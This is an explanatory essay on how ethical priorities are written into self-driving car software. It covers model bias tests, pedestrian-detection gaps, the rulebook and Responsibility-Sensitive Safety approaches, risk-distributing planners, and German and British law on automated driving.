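The results differed greatly between models. Qwen-3 chose to stop in 92 per cent of scenes when the description didn't mention gender, but in only 61 per cent when the pedestrian was described as female and 10 per cent when the pedestrian was described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 chose to stop 95 per cent of the time for pedestrians described as paralysed and at least 99.6 per cent of the time for every other disability category. GPT-4o's differences were mostly not statistically significant.

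Yoldas and colleagues also tested models on photographs. They couldn't find photographs that were identical except for the pedestrian, so they asked each model to guess the person's characteristics and compared its decisions across those guesses. In scenes where Qwen-2.5-VL had already said that the car needed to stop for the person to cross safely, it chose to stop for 7 per cent of the people it classed as "fair white" and for none of those it classed as dark-skinned. A model that fails to stop for 93 per cent of the people it classes as white in such scenes isn't fit to drive, whatever its biases.

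The researchers acknowledge that the photograph test is less robust because other features of a scene may influence the answers. None of the models was driving a car, but most were small enough to run on a vehicle's own computer. On average, the models chose to stop more often when they had no information about the pedestrian's identity, so removing that information may reduce the bias.

### Whom does the software fail to detect?

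A car can also treat people unequally by failing to detect some of them more often than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight research detectors on 8,311 street images in which people had labelled the pedestrians by age and gender and, in one of the four datasets, by skin tone. These were the average shares of pedestrians that the detectors missed:

| Comparison | First group missed | Second group missed |
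|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.9% | 23.8% |
| Women and men, by day | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| Women and men, at night | 36.6% | 33.2% |
| Darker and lighter skin | 29.7% | 30.2% |

The difference by age is by far the largest, and better detectors didn't eliminate it. The detector that did best on adults missed 5.1 per cent of them but 26.6 per cent of children. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because children are smaller and take up less of the image.

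The evidence on skin tone is mixed. The average difference in the table isn't statistically significant, and the three detectors with a significant difference missed lighter-skinned people more often. But *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a newer study of detection bias, cites earlier research in which detectors missed darker-skinned people more often. All these tests used research software on camera images. A commercial car that combines several sensors and many frames should miss far fewer people, though it may still have more trouble detecting children.

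These differences make the braking threshold harder to choose. If the software gives children lower scores, using the same threshold for everyone protects children less than adults. Engineers could lower the threshold for small figures, or near schools, and accept more needless braking. That would only make up for the lower scores, not value a child's life above an adult's. But somebody would have to decide whether equal treatment means using the same threshold for everyone or giving everyone the same chance of being detected.

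### Are these just ordinary engineering trade-offs?

An engineer could reply that none of this is new. Road designers have long traded speed against safety when they set speed limits and decide how far drivers must be able to see before a crossing. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, rates hazards by how severe they are, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. Governments also put a price on safety. In recent years, the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one death at about $13 million.

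In a cost-benefit analysis of the crossing with the bus shelter, slowing down on 100 million approaches adds about 56,000 hours of travel time and prevents one collision. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, the delay costs $1.1 million. If one in 20 of the people hit would die, the deaths prevented are worth $650,000 per collision. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the injuries prevented are worth at least another $460,000 or so per collision. If people step out twice as often, preventing deaths is enough to justify slowing down.

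The reply is right that engineers have good methods for making these trade-offs, and a company that does the calculation is acting more responsibly than a driver who never thinks about it. But the calculation depends on values that somebody must choose, such as the price of an injury. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. The passengers save time by exposing the pedestrian to a risk from which she gains nothing.

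An ordinary calculation can also produce an unfair result. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim would have earned. If a company based H on the compensation it expected to pay, its cars would drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones, even if its engineers made no mathematical error and the cars broke no traffic law.

Who makes these judgements also matters. Public authorities set speed limits, so residents who think a crossing is dangerous can ask for a lower one. But they can't ask a company to change its cars' braking threshold if the company keeps it secret.

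## How can ethical priorities be written into driving software?

Someone has to write down the priorities behind a car's braking threshold before anyone can question or test the threshold. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ in how freely the planner may trade one goal against another and in which numbers people have to choose.

### A stopped lorry and a double yellow line

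A self-driving car on a two-lane American road might come up behind a lorry that has stopped in the lane. The car can get past only by putting its left wheels over a double yellow line, which drivers may not cross to overtake. Most people would check that the oncoming lane is clear and go round. If the car's planner treats the line as a hard constraint, the car will wait until the lorry moves.

The Stanford engineers J. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton treat avoiding a collision as a stricter requirement than staying within lane lines. Their chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, a German book on automated driving, connects the planner's mathematics with two traditions in ethics. Constraints resemble the rules of deontology, the ethics of duties, which hold whatever the consequences. A cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that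 a single cost function could capture all of a car's ethics. They also question the value of calculating accident outcomes in great detail, because the car perceives the people and objects around it imperfectly.

Using hard constraints for everything doesn't work either. If the lorry, the line and an oncoming car leave no path that satisfies every constraint, the calculation has no solution and the car has no plan. Engineers can therefore let the planner break constraints but add a penalty for each violation, with the largest penalties for the most important constraints.

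Suppose the software assigns one penalty point for each second of expected delay, 10 for each second over the line and a million for a collision. Passing the lorry takes four seconds, or 40 points, so the car goes round if the expected wait is longer than 40 seconds. It won't pull out in front of an oncoming car. If the engineers raise the penalty for crossing the line to 100 points a second, the car waits unless the expected delay is almost seven minutes. The chapter in *Autonomes Fahren* warns that even small changes in such weights can produce behaviour that reflects "very different virtues".

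The same penalties also apply in emergencies. If the car comes round a bend at 80 km/h and finds the lorry 25 metres ahead, it is too close to stop even on dry asphalt but can still swerve. If the other lane is empty, it crosses the line, although nobody wrote a rule for this case.

*Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) applies related methods to a pedestrian crossing. Thornton's software estimates how likely a pedestrian is to cross and sets the car's acceleration accordingly. It uses the kind of decision process that Roff had expected self-driving cars to rely on. Thornton tested it in real time in an experimental vehicle on a closed course.

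### Ranking rules instead of pricing them

Scoring every goal in penalty points lets the planner trade any goal against any other. In the invented example, a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision adds 100 points on average, which is less than the penalty for a two-minute delay, so the planner would accept the risk to avoid the delay. Few engineers would choose that trade deliberately, but with dozens of penalties to set, they could easily allow it by accident.

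In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car developer nuTonomy propose ranking the rules instead. Each rule is a formula that scores a possible outcome. The score is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and rises with the severity of the violation. A speeding rule might measure how long the car exceeds 45 km/h, so that a car with a good reason to speed does so as briefly as possible. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. They don't rule out any outcome completely, because the car must still choose when every option is terrible.

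When the rules are fully ranked, the planner compares two paths by the highest-ranked rule first. It chooses the path that breaks that rule less, however badly that path does on the others. It uses the second rule only if the paths tie on the first, as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters match. Ranking the rule against collisions above the rule against crossing a double line gives the right answer for the lorry in an emergency.

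A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. Suppose a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it inside the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If the rulebook treats getting stuck as worse than leaving the lane or passing too close, but doesn't rank those two against each other, the car should pass the obstacle but could do so either way. It will squeeze past if a developer ranks lane-keeping above clearance, and cross the boundary if the ranking is reversed.

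Censi and colleagues prove that developers can make a rulebook more specific without reversing any preference it already contains. Developers can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom. A country could therefore fix the most important priorities by law, ideally after a public debate, and let developers fill in the rest. Cars could learn how much clearance to leave from local driving, because the safety rules would still rank above anything they learned.

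If a planner ranks its rules strictly instead of weighting them against each other, the smallest gain on a higher rule overrides any loss on a lower one. For example, if the top rule is to minimise the chance of hitting a pedestrian, the car must choose a path with a one-in-a-billion chance over one with a two-in-a-billion chance, even if that means crawling down every street. Designers can tell the planner to ignore differences that small, but then they have to set a threshold, which brings back the trade-off between safety and time.

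Ranking collisions by fault raises another difficulty. Censi and colleagues rank collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than collisions caused by someone else. In one example, the car can't stop and must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle, so it stays in its lane. Taken literally, this ranking would make the car run over a pedestrian who stepped out illegally rather than scrape an oncoming van. Placing the rule about harm to human bodies above both collision rules would prevent that.

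### A formula for a safe distance

To rank collisions by fault, a planner needs a definition of fault that a computer can apply. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) offers one in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers work at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from the fact that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and the only way to avoid that risk is to stay parked. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident. It expresses mathematically the duty of care, which is the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others.

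The model has five rules. The car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must be careful where it can't see far. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so.

For the first rule, RSS calculates the shortest safe distance between a car and the one in front. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes more gently than the one in front. The safe distance is:

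d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

- d is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the greatest acceleration the rear car may use during that time.
- b_min is the least deceleration with which the rear car then brakes.
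- b_max is the greatest deceleration it expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the last two are the braking distances of the two cars.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and that ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.2 metres before it brakes and 27.7 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 12.1 metres. The safe distance is 7.2 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 metres.

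When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for the first ρ seconds. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the distance is unsafe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_max and never reverses. The following car starts at a safe distance, so a collision can happen only after the distance becomes unsafe. When it first becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room for the proper response, which either restores a safe distance or stops the car without a collision. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe again. With several vehicles nearby, the car works out the proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest.

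The proof holds only if its assumptions do, and choosing them involves a value judgement. If the rear car is programmed for a front car that brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it needs a gap of only 19 metres. More cars then fit on the road, but the rear car may hit the front car if the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car is programmed for a front car that could stop instantly, it needs 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

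The required gap also depends on grip. On packed snow, a car that can count on braking at only 2 m/s² needs to stay more than 38 metres behind one that may brake at 4 m/s². A car that misjudges its grip can therefore obey the formula exactly and still follow too closely.

Engineers can add RSS to any planner, which is a practical advantage. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on the model, calls it a "safety seal" for a self-driving car's decisions and proposes a version that would help human drivers brake in time. However, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, notes that its proper responses may be "quite harsh" by measures other than safety, such as comfort and fuel use.

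The distance formula has no term for harm. Unless engineers vary its parameters by vehicle type, it requires the same gap behind a motorcyclist as behind a lorry. It also treats every distance above the minimum as equally safe, so the planner can't use it to decide how to divide the remaining risk among road users.

### A formula for dividing risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) divide that risk explicitly in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023. In a press release, their university called the result the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making either/or choices (TUM, 2023).

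One planner calculates the risk that each candidate path poses to every road user. It sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk and scores the rest with a cost function.

As before, risk is collision probability, here p, times harm, H. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives p. H runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the greatest possible harm, and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A hit by road user B, that change is:

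Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,600 kg car doing 40 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. She is doing 15 km/h and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Her speed changes by almost 24 km/h and the car's by little more than 1 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used US crash records to convert these changes in speed into a probability of serious injury, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

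Four of their five ethical principles appear in the risk part of the cost function:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- J_B is the average risk to all road users. Minimising it reduces the overall risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. Minimising it makes their risks more equal.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. Minimising it protects the person who could be hurt worst.
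- J_R adds up each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility for it, r, which is at least 0 and always less than 1. Subtracting it makes the planner give less weight to the risk of someone who caused the danger.

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M determine how much each principle counts. The fifth principle, the maximum acceptable risk, is a limit rather than a term in the sum. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed that limit, the car stays behind. If every path exceeds it, the planner selects a path based on risk alone, without considering comfort or travel time.

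Responsibility for a collision can come from breaking a traffic rule or from having had more room to avoid the collision. A driver who hits the car ahead, for example, usually had more room. Drivers of heavy vehicles always bear a little responsibility, because their vehicles add more danger to the road. This expresses Kauppinen's argument about recklessness in numbers.

The formula for J_R also shows how easily a small slip can reverse an ethical rule. J_B is an average, but the preprint gives J_R as a sum. With ten road users, J_B adds one tenth of each person's risk, while J_R would subtract two tenths of the risk to someone with a responsibility of 0.2. The planner would then get a better score by putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues clearly intend the opposite, and dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix the problem. Their simulations didn't include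 J_R, so the slip doesn't affect their results.

### Three plans, three ideas of fairness

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist and its planner has three plans left. The risks are invented:

| Plan | Risk to occupant | Risk to cyclist | Total | Greatest risk to one person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
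| C | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.009 | 0.0045 | 0 |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses A, which leaves the cyclist with five times the occupant's risk. One that protects whoever faces the greatest risk chooses B. One that only equalises risk chooses C, although C is worse than B for both people. Philosophers call this levelling down, and most regard it as a strong objection to valuing equality alone.

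A ceiling of 0.0042 per person allows only plan B. Raising it to 0.0046 also allows plan C, and lowering it to 0.0039 rules out all three plans. A ceiling that looks like a simple safety standard can therefore settle the choice before the planner compares any costs.

Combining the principles doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose the planner uses only J_B and J_E. It chooses A if w_E is less than w_B/6, B if w_E is between w_B/6 and w_B, and C if w_E is greater than w_B. At equal weights B and C tie, even though C leaves both people worse off than B. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all their principles equal weight in their tests, though J_M could break such a tie.

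Using J_M wouldn't necessarily lead to B, however, because J_M depends only on how badly somebody could be hurt, not how likely that is. If a collision would injure the cyclist equally badly under all three plans, and injure her more than the occupant, J_M is the same for all of them. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, whose own planner is described below, a published comment on the 2023 paper argued that some of its principles had been taken out of context and could directly conflict.

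Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some came from recordings, and researchers had designed others to be dangerous. They covered cities, country roads and motorways in places including the United States, Europe and China. For comparison, the team also ran a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

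Most risks were close to zero, so the team compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner left the car with about the same risk as the selfish one, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The simulated crashes were less conclusive, with similar total harm to pedestrians and cyclists under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in their risk model.

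### Looking from the other road user's side

A car can overtake safely and still frighten the driver it passes, who may not have seen it in her blind spot. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) argues that planning software does not account for this because it calculates risk only from the car's own point of view.

Two people in the same encounter can face different risks, because one may be more badly hurt or less able to predict what the other will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that Geisslinger's planner accounts for neither difference. That seems too harsh about injury, since the planner's harm formula assigns a cyclist a far larger change of speed than a car in a collision. But the planner does ignore how well other people can predict the car.

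One planner estimates each risk twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's. In egoistic mode it minimises only the first, in altruistic mode only the second, and in collective mode the average of the two. In every mode it also tries to follow its route at the intended speed.

The researchers ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. No good model yet exists of how other drivers predict what a self-driving car will do, so they set that uncertainty to low, moderate or high by hand. Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. Altruistic planning had the worst overall result because it put the car in much more danger without consistently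 protecting others much better than collective planning did.

Considering other road users didn't always slow the car down. It merged into a narrow gap when they could predict its movements well, and otherwise waited for a larger one. At the T-junctions, it covered on average about 1 per cent less distance in collective mode than in egoistic mode. If that held on real roads, protecting others would delay passengers very little.

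### Teaching priorities by trial and error

Engineers can also use such a formula to train a neural network. Li and Okhrin (2025) did this in *Learning to Drive Ethically* using reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually learns to prefer those that earn more reward. Their software, EthicAR, earns points for making progress, keeping a steady speed and arriving. It loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

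EthicAR also has a separate ethical cost, a weighted sum of Geisslinger's J_B, J_E and J_M. Training looks for the driving policy that maximises:

reward − λ·(cost − limit)

While the cost is above the limit, λ rises and increases the penalty for exceeding it. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls and training can give more weight to driving well. Because high-risk moments are rare, training repeats them more often than ordinary ones. In the training runs, only the full version of EthicAR learned to stay within the limit; versions without the extra repetition or without a memory of recent events did not.

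Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public recordings, for the equivalent of about 42 hours of driving, and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a selfish version, whose cost included only the car's own risk, and a standard agent with no risk cost at all. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
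| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

In one scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard agent tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room, while the ethical version stayed behind.

The selfish version achieved about nine-tenths of the drop from 0.398 to 0.071, because a car that avoids crashes to protect itself also avoids hitting other people. The remaining difference between the two versions is smaller than the variation in either version's results. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car, but with the loosest limit the selfish version had the lower risk to itself. A sound ethical formula also doesn't help much if the software fails to learn it. When they removed the software's memory, the ethical version put others at more risk than the selfish one did under the strictest limit,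 at 0.213 against 0.158.

Training also makes the priorities harder to inspect. Anyone can read the cost formula, but the finished network contains only what it learned from that formula, so a regulator would have to test how the car drives.

### What simulations leave out

All three studies of dividing risk judged their software mainly by the same kind of risk estimate it was designed to reduce. If the estimate is wrong, the planner can score very well and still endanger people. Geisslinger and colleagues also checked their estimates against simulated crashes, and in those simulations the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists largely disappeared.

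In both Geisslinger's and Tolksdorf's simulations, other road users didn't react to the car. On a real street, a driver might brake when the car merges, and a pedestrian might learn that it always gives way. Without such reactions in the simulation, Geisslinger and colleagues couldn't test whether their responsibility principle encourages people to behave more carefully.

The simulations also make perception much easier than it is on the road. Li and Okhrin assumed that the software has reliable data on where everyone is. To calculate risks to pedestrians and cyclists, they even used the paths these people later took, with some random error added. If a real car's perception system misses a pedestrian, none of these formulas can include the risk to her.

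Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why a more realistic simulator wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicts the crash rate of one driving policy. Engineers then change the policy, and once in 100 million times the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers. Predicting the old policy's crash rate may not have required modelling that confusion, so the simulator's accuracy on the old policy doesn't prove that it is right about the new one.

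Real driving is a better test but a very slow one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and they argue that engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

### Do any cars on the road use these methods?

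The clearest claim comes from nuTonomy, where Censi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the company used rulebooks to specify how its self-driving cars should behave. They cautioned in a footnote that the description might not match the company's current or future products, and that the examples weren't the exact rules it used.

Mobileye designed RSS for commercial use. Its papers explain and prove the model but don't show which numbers any car on the road uses. Geisslinger, Tolksdorf, Li and their colleagues report only simulations. No robotaxi now in service is publicly known to divide risk with a formula like theirs.

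## What makes ethical judgement hard to specify in code?

To divide risk with a formula, a company would first have to choose the weights and limits. Germany and Britain have passed laws on how self-driving cars should behave, but neither law sets those numbers.

### German law puts life first

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car industry executives and a bishop, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 rules. When a car can no longer avoid all harm, it must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. It must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It must not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be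 justifiable".

The commission also said that nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court judges the driver's culpability afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, but a programmer has to decide what the car will do before the situation arises.

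The government turned part of this into a bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which parliament passed later that year. In the bill's wording, section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

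This rules out a car that prefers children to pensioners. It doesn't settle whether a car may steer towards one person to save three, because the section omits both the commission's ban on offsetting victims and its permission to reduce the number of injuries. The explanatory notes only refer to the commission's report. The ranking also applies only when harm is unavoidable, so it doesn't help an engineer choose a speed for passing a school.

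### British law asks for a careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

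The Department for Transport published a draft, *Automated vehicles*, in June 2026. Its ten principles cover all driving, not just emergencies. For example, the cars should obey traffic law, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The consultation closed on 9 September. In October, the technology trade association techUK wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department still had to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final text.

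In 2020 the European Commission published a report by independent experts with twenty recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility (ETSC, *Ethics of automated vehicles*, 2020). The recommendations give engineers a list of concerns to address, but carmakers have no legal duty to follow them. A draft United Nations regulation, which may come into force in early 2027, would require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, much like the British standard.

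### Careful driving has no number

A careful and competent driver would slow down when passing a primary school at half past three in light rain, on a road with a 30 mph limit and parked vans on both sides. But the standard doesn't determine whether to slow to 25, 20 or 15 mph, and an engineer testing the software needs a speed above which it fails.

The Department for Transport had asked the public and industry to define careful and competent driving, but no clear definition emerged. People described behaviour such as anticipating hazards and driving smoothly. The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, object that the draft only requires a car to "seek to" minimise risk, and want a duty to take active steps. That would make the principle stricter but no more exact, and a duty to minimise risk, taken literally,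 would prevent the car from driving at all.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. Even a fleet that killed nobody would have to drive about 600 million miles before we could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was lower. A thousand cars driving 60,000 miles a year each would take ten years to do that. The British figure also covers all drivers, and crash records don't show which drivers were careful, so the rate for careful drivers would have to be estimated.

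Another option is to let examiners decide. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess people, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing automated lane-keeping systems with a driver good enough to enter an examiners' training programme. An examiner can judge that 20 mph was too fast for that street in that rain without a formula. But she can't review ten million simulated miles every time a company changes its software, and another examiner might disagree with her about whether the car should pass.

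Legal standards for perception are just as vague. The draft principles say that cars should detect hazards but don't say how far away or how reliably. The difference is that once somebody chooses a figure for perception, such as detecting 99.99 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, engineers can measure whether the car achieves it.

### Good rules conflict

The Deutscher Bundestag bill deals with a conflict much like the one over the stopped lorry and the double yellow line. Under the bill, if a driverless car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping, and suggest a manoeuvre to a remote human supervisor. If the supervisor approves, the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. The supervisor can also suggest a manoeuvre, but the car must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

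A supervisor can help a car stuck behind a stopped lorry because the car can wait. The bill's notes exclude brief disturbances during driving, which the car must handle alone, so a supervisor can't help when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead.

Ethical rules can conflict with each other. The Ethics Commission allows programming that reduces the number of injuries but forbids offsetting victims against one another. It reconciles the two by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination, which can harm a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed. Programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified in the same way if it reduced every road user's risk equally.

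An invented example shows how demanding that condition is. A car can't stop in time, and there are three people in one lane and one person in the other. The group is equally likely to be in the car's lane or the next one. If the car always stays in its lane, each of the four has a one-in-two chance of being hit. If it always steers towards the smaller number, someone equally likely to be any of the four has a one-in-four chance. But someone who always walks alone is certain to be hit, while people who always walk in groups are safe. The rule halves the expected number of victims but still fails the condition, because people's habits differ.

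The commission thought that saving as many people as possible might be reasonable when several lives are already in immediate danger, but it could not reach a consensus and asked for further study.

Its rule about bystanders has a similar gap. Under this rule, people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't. If a lorry is coming straight at a robotaxi and the only escape is a pavement with a man on it, the robotaxi must stay on the road. If the only escape is a cycle lane, the answer depends on whether a cyclist is "involved" in creating traffic risks, and the rule doesn't define that word. The commission also says that nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for others.

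### Deaths, injuries and delays have no agreed exchange rate

Suppose a car has two ways past an obstruction. One has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, and the other has a one-in-50 chance of breaking a cyclist's leg. Over 10,000 cars, the first would kill one pedestrian on average, and the second would leave 200 cyclists with a broken leg.

A planner that puts life strictly first chooses the 200 broken legs, and would also choose 2,000. Governments that put a money value on road injuries often count a serious injury as roughly a tenth of a death. On that scale, 200 broken legs are as bad as about 20 deaths, so the car should take the first path. German law makes life the highest priority but doesn't specify whether even the smallest risk of death outweighs any number of injuries.

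Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Many people think this is true of life and convenience, and would refuse to say how many hours of delay are as bad as a death. Every speed limit above walking pace implies some exchange rate between the two, but that doesn't mean people have agreed to it. Someone who accepts a 30 mph limit on one street but demands 20 mph on an equally dangerous one has implied two different rates, and may reject both when she sees them written down.

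A planner needs a number or a ranking even if these values have no common measure. Software can calculate with any weights its designers give it, so the difficulty is justifying those weights to the pedestrian, the cyclist and the passengers.

### The rules assume facts, but the car has probabilities

At night, something blows or runs into the road just ahead of a car that can't stop in time. The software estimates a 2 per cent chance that it is a person and a 98 per cent chance that it is a bin bag. The car could avoid it by steering into a row of parked cars.

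If the object ahead were certainly a person, the German rule would clearly favour swerving into parked cars, because it treats damage to property as better than injury to people. But if the chance of a person were 2 per cent, a car that always swerved would hit parked cars to avoid bin bags 49 times for every time it spared a person. At 0.1 per cent, it would do so 999 times, and each collision might hurt its own passengers. Few people would want that, but the rule doesn't set a probability below which the car should stop swerving.

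The Ethics Commission knew its rules were ahead of the technology. It wrote that no system could yet reliably assess an accident's consequences in the way textbook cases assume. Nyholm reports that the critic Nassim JafariNaimi doubts more broadly that principles which seem to solve an experiment's scenarios will work in uncertain real situations.

Engineers can correct the software's probabilities by checking what the objects turned out to be, but they can't find the right threshold that way.

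### A tiny change can reverse a ranked choice

Ranking rules avoids the need for an exchange rate, but it makes the planner very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a car has three plans, with these invented risks:

| Plan | Risk of a death, per million | Risk of a serious injury, per million |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30,000 |
| B | 108 | 20,000 |
| C | 116 | 10,000 |

A planner that ranks deaths strictly above injuries chooses A. If the next camera image lowers the estimate for C from 116 to 99, the planner switches to C, and the risk of injury falls by two thirds. That is a change of only about 15 per cent in the estimate, less than the typical error in a pedestrian's speed after five frames of tracking. A car that recalculates ten times a second could keep switching between the plans and weave.

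A planner that counts a serious injury as a tenth of a death gives totals of 3,100 for A, 2,108 for B and 1,116 for C. It chooses C, the lowest, and changing the risk of death by 17 doesn't alter that choice. A change that small could also make this planner switch, but only if two totals were nearly equal, in which case the two options would be almost equally bad by its own measure.

Engineers could tell the ranking planner to ignore small differences in the risk of death, say up to 10 per million. A and B then tie on deaths, and B wins because it causes fewer injuries. B and C also tie on deaths, and C wins on injuries. But A's risk of death is 16 per million lower than C's, so A beats C. Every plan now loses to another, so the planner has no best choice.

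Sorting the risks into fixed bands, such as 100 to 109 and 110 to 119, removes the circle. A and B share a band, so the planner chooses B. But if the estimate for B rises from 108 to 110, B moves to the next band and the planner goes back to A. Engineers can also make the car keep its current plan until another is clearly better. That stops the weaving, though the car may keep following a plan it chose because of a measurement error. Both fixes are ordinary engineering, but each adds a number that the ethical rule didn't contain.

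### What would the right answer be?

Engineers can usually find out when perception software makes a mistake. For example, a car doing 40 km/h detects a vague shape at the roadside and classifies it as probably a bin. Two seconds later, the car is 22 metres closer and its cameras clearly show a child. Engineers can go back through the recording, label the shape as a child in every earlier frame, and calculate how late the software was to recognise the child. They can do this for thousands of recordings and use the labels to test the next version.

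Suppose the car passes a cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare, and nothing happens. Engineers can measure the distance from the recording to within a few centimetres, but they can't tell from it whether that was enough. The outcome is weak evidence, because a reckless pass usually ends without a collision too, and a careful driver can still hit a child who runs out from behind a van. To judge the decision, engineers have to know how much risk was acceptable, which is what they were trying to specify.

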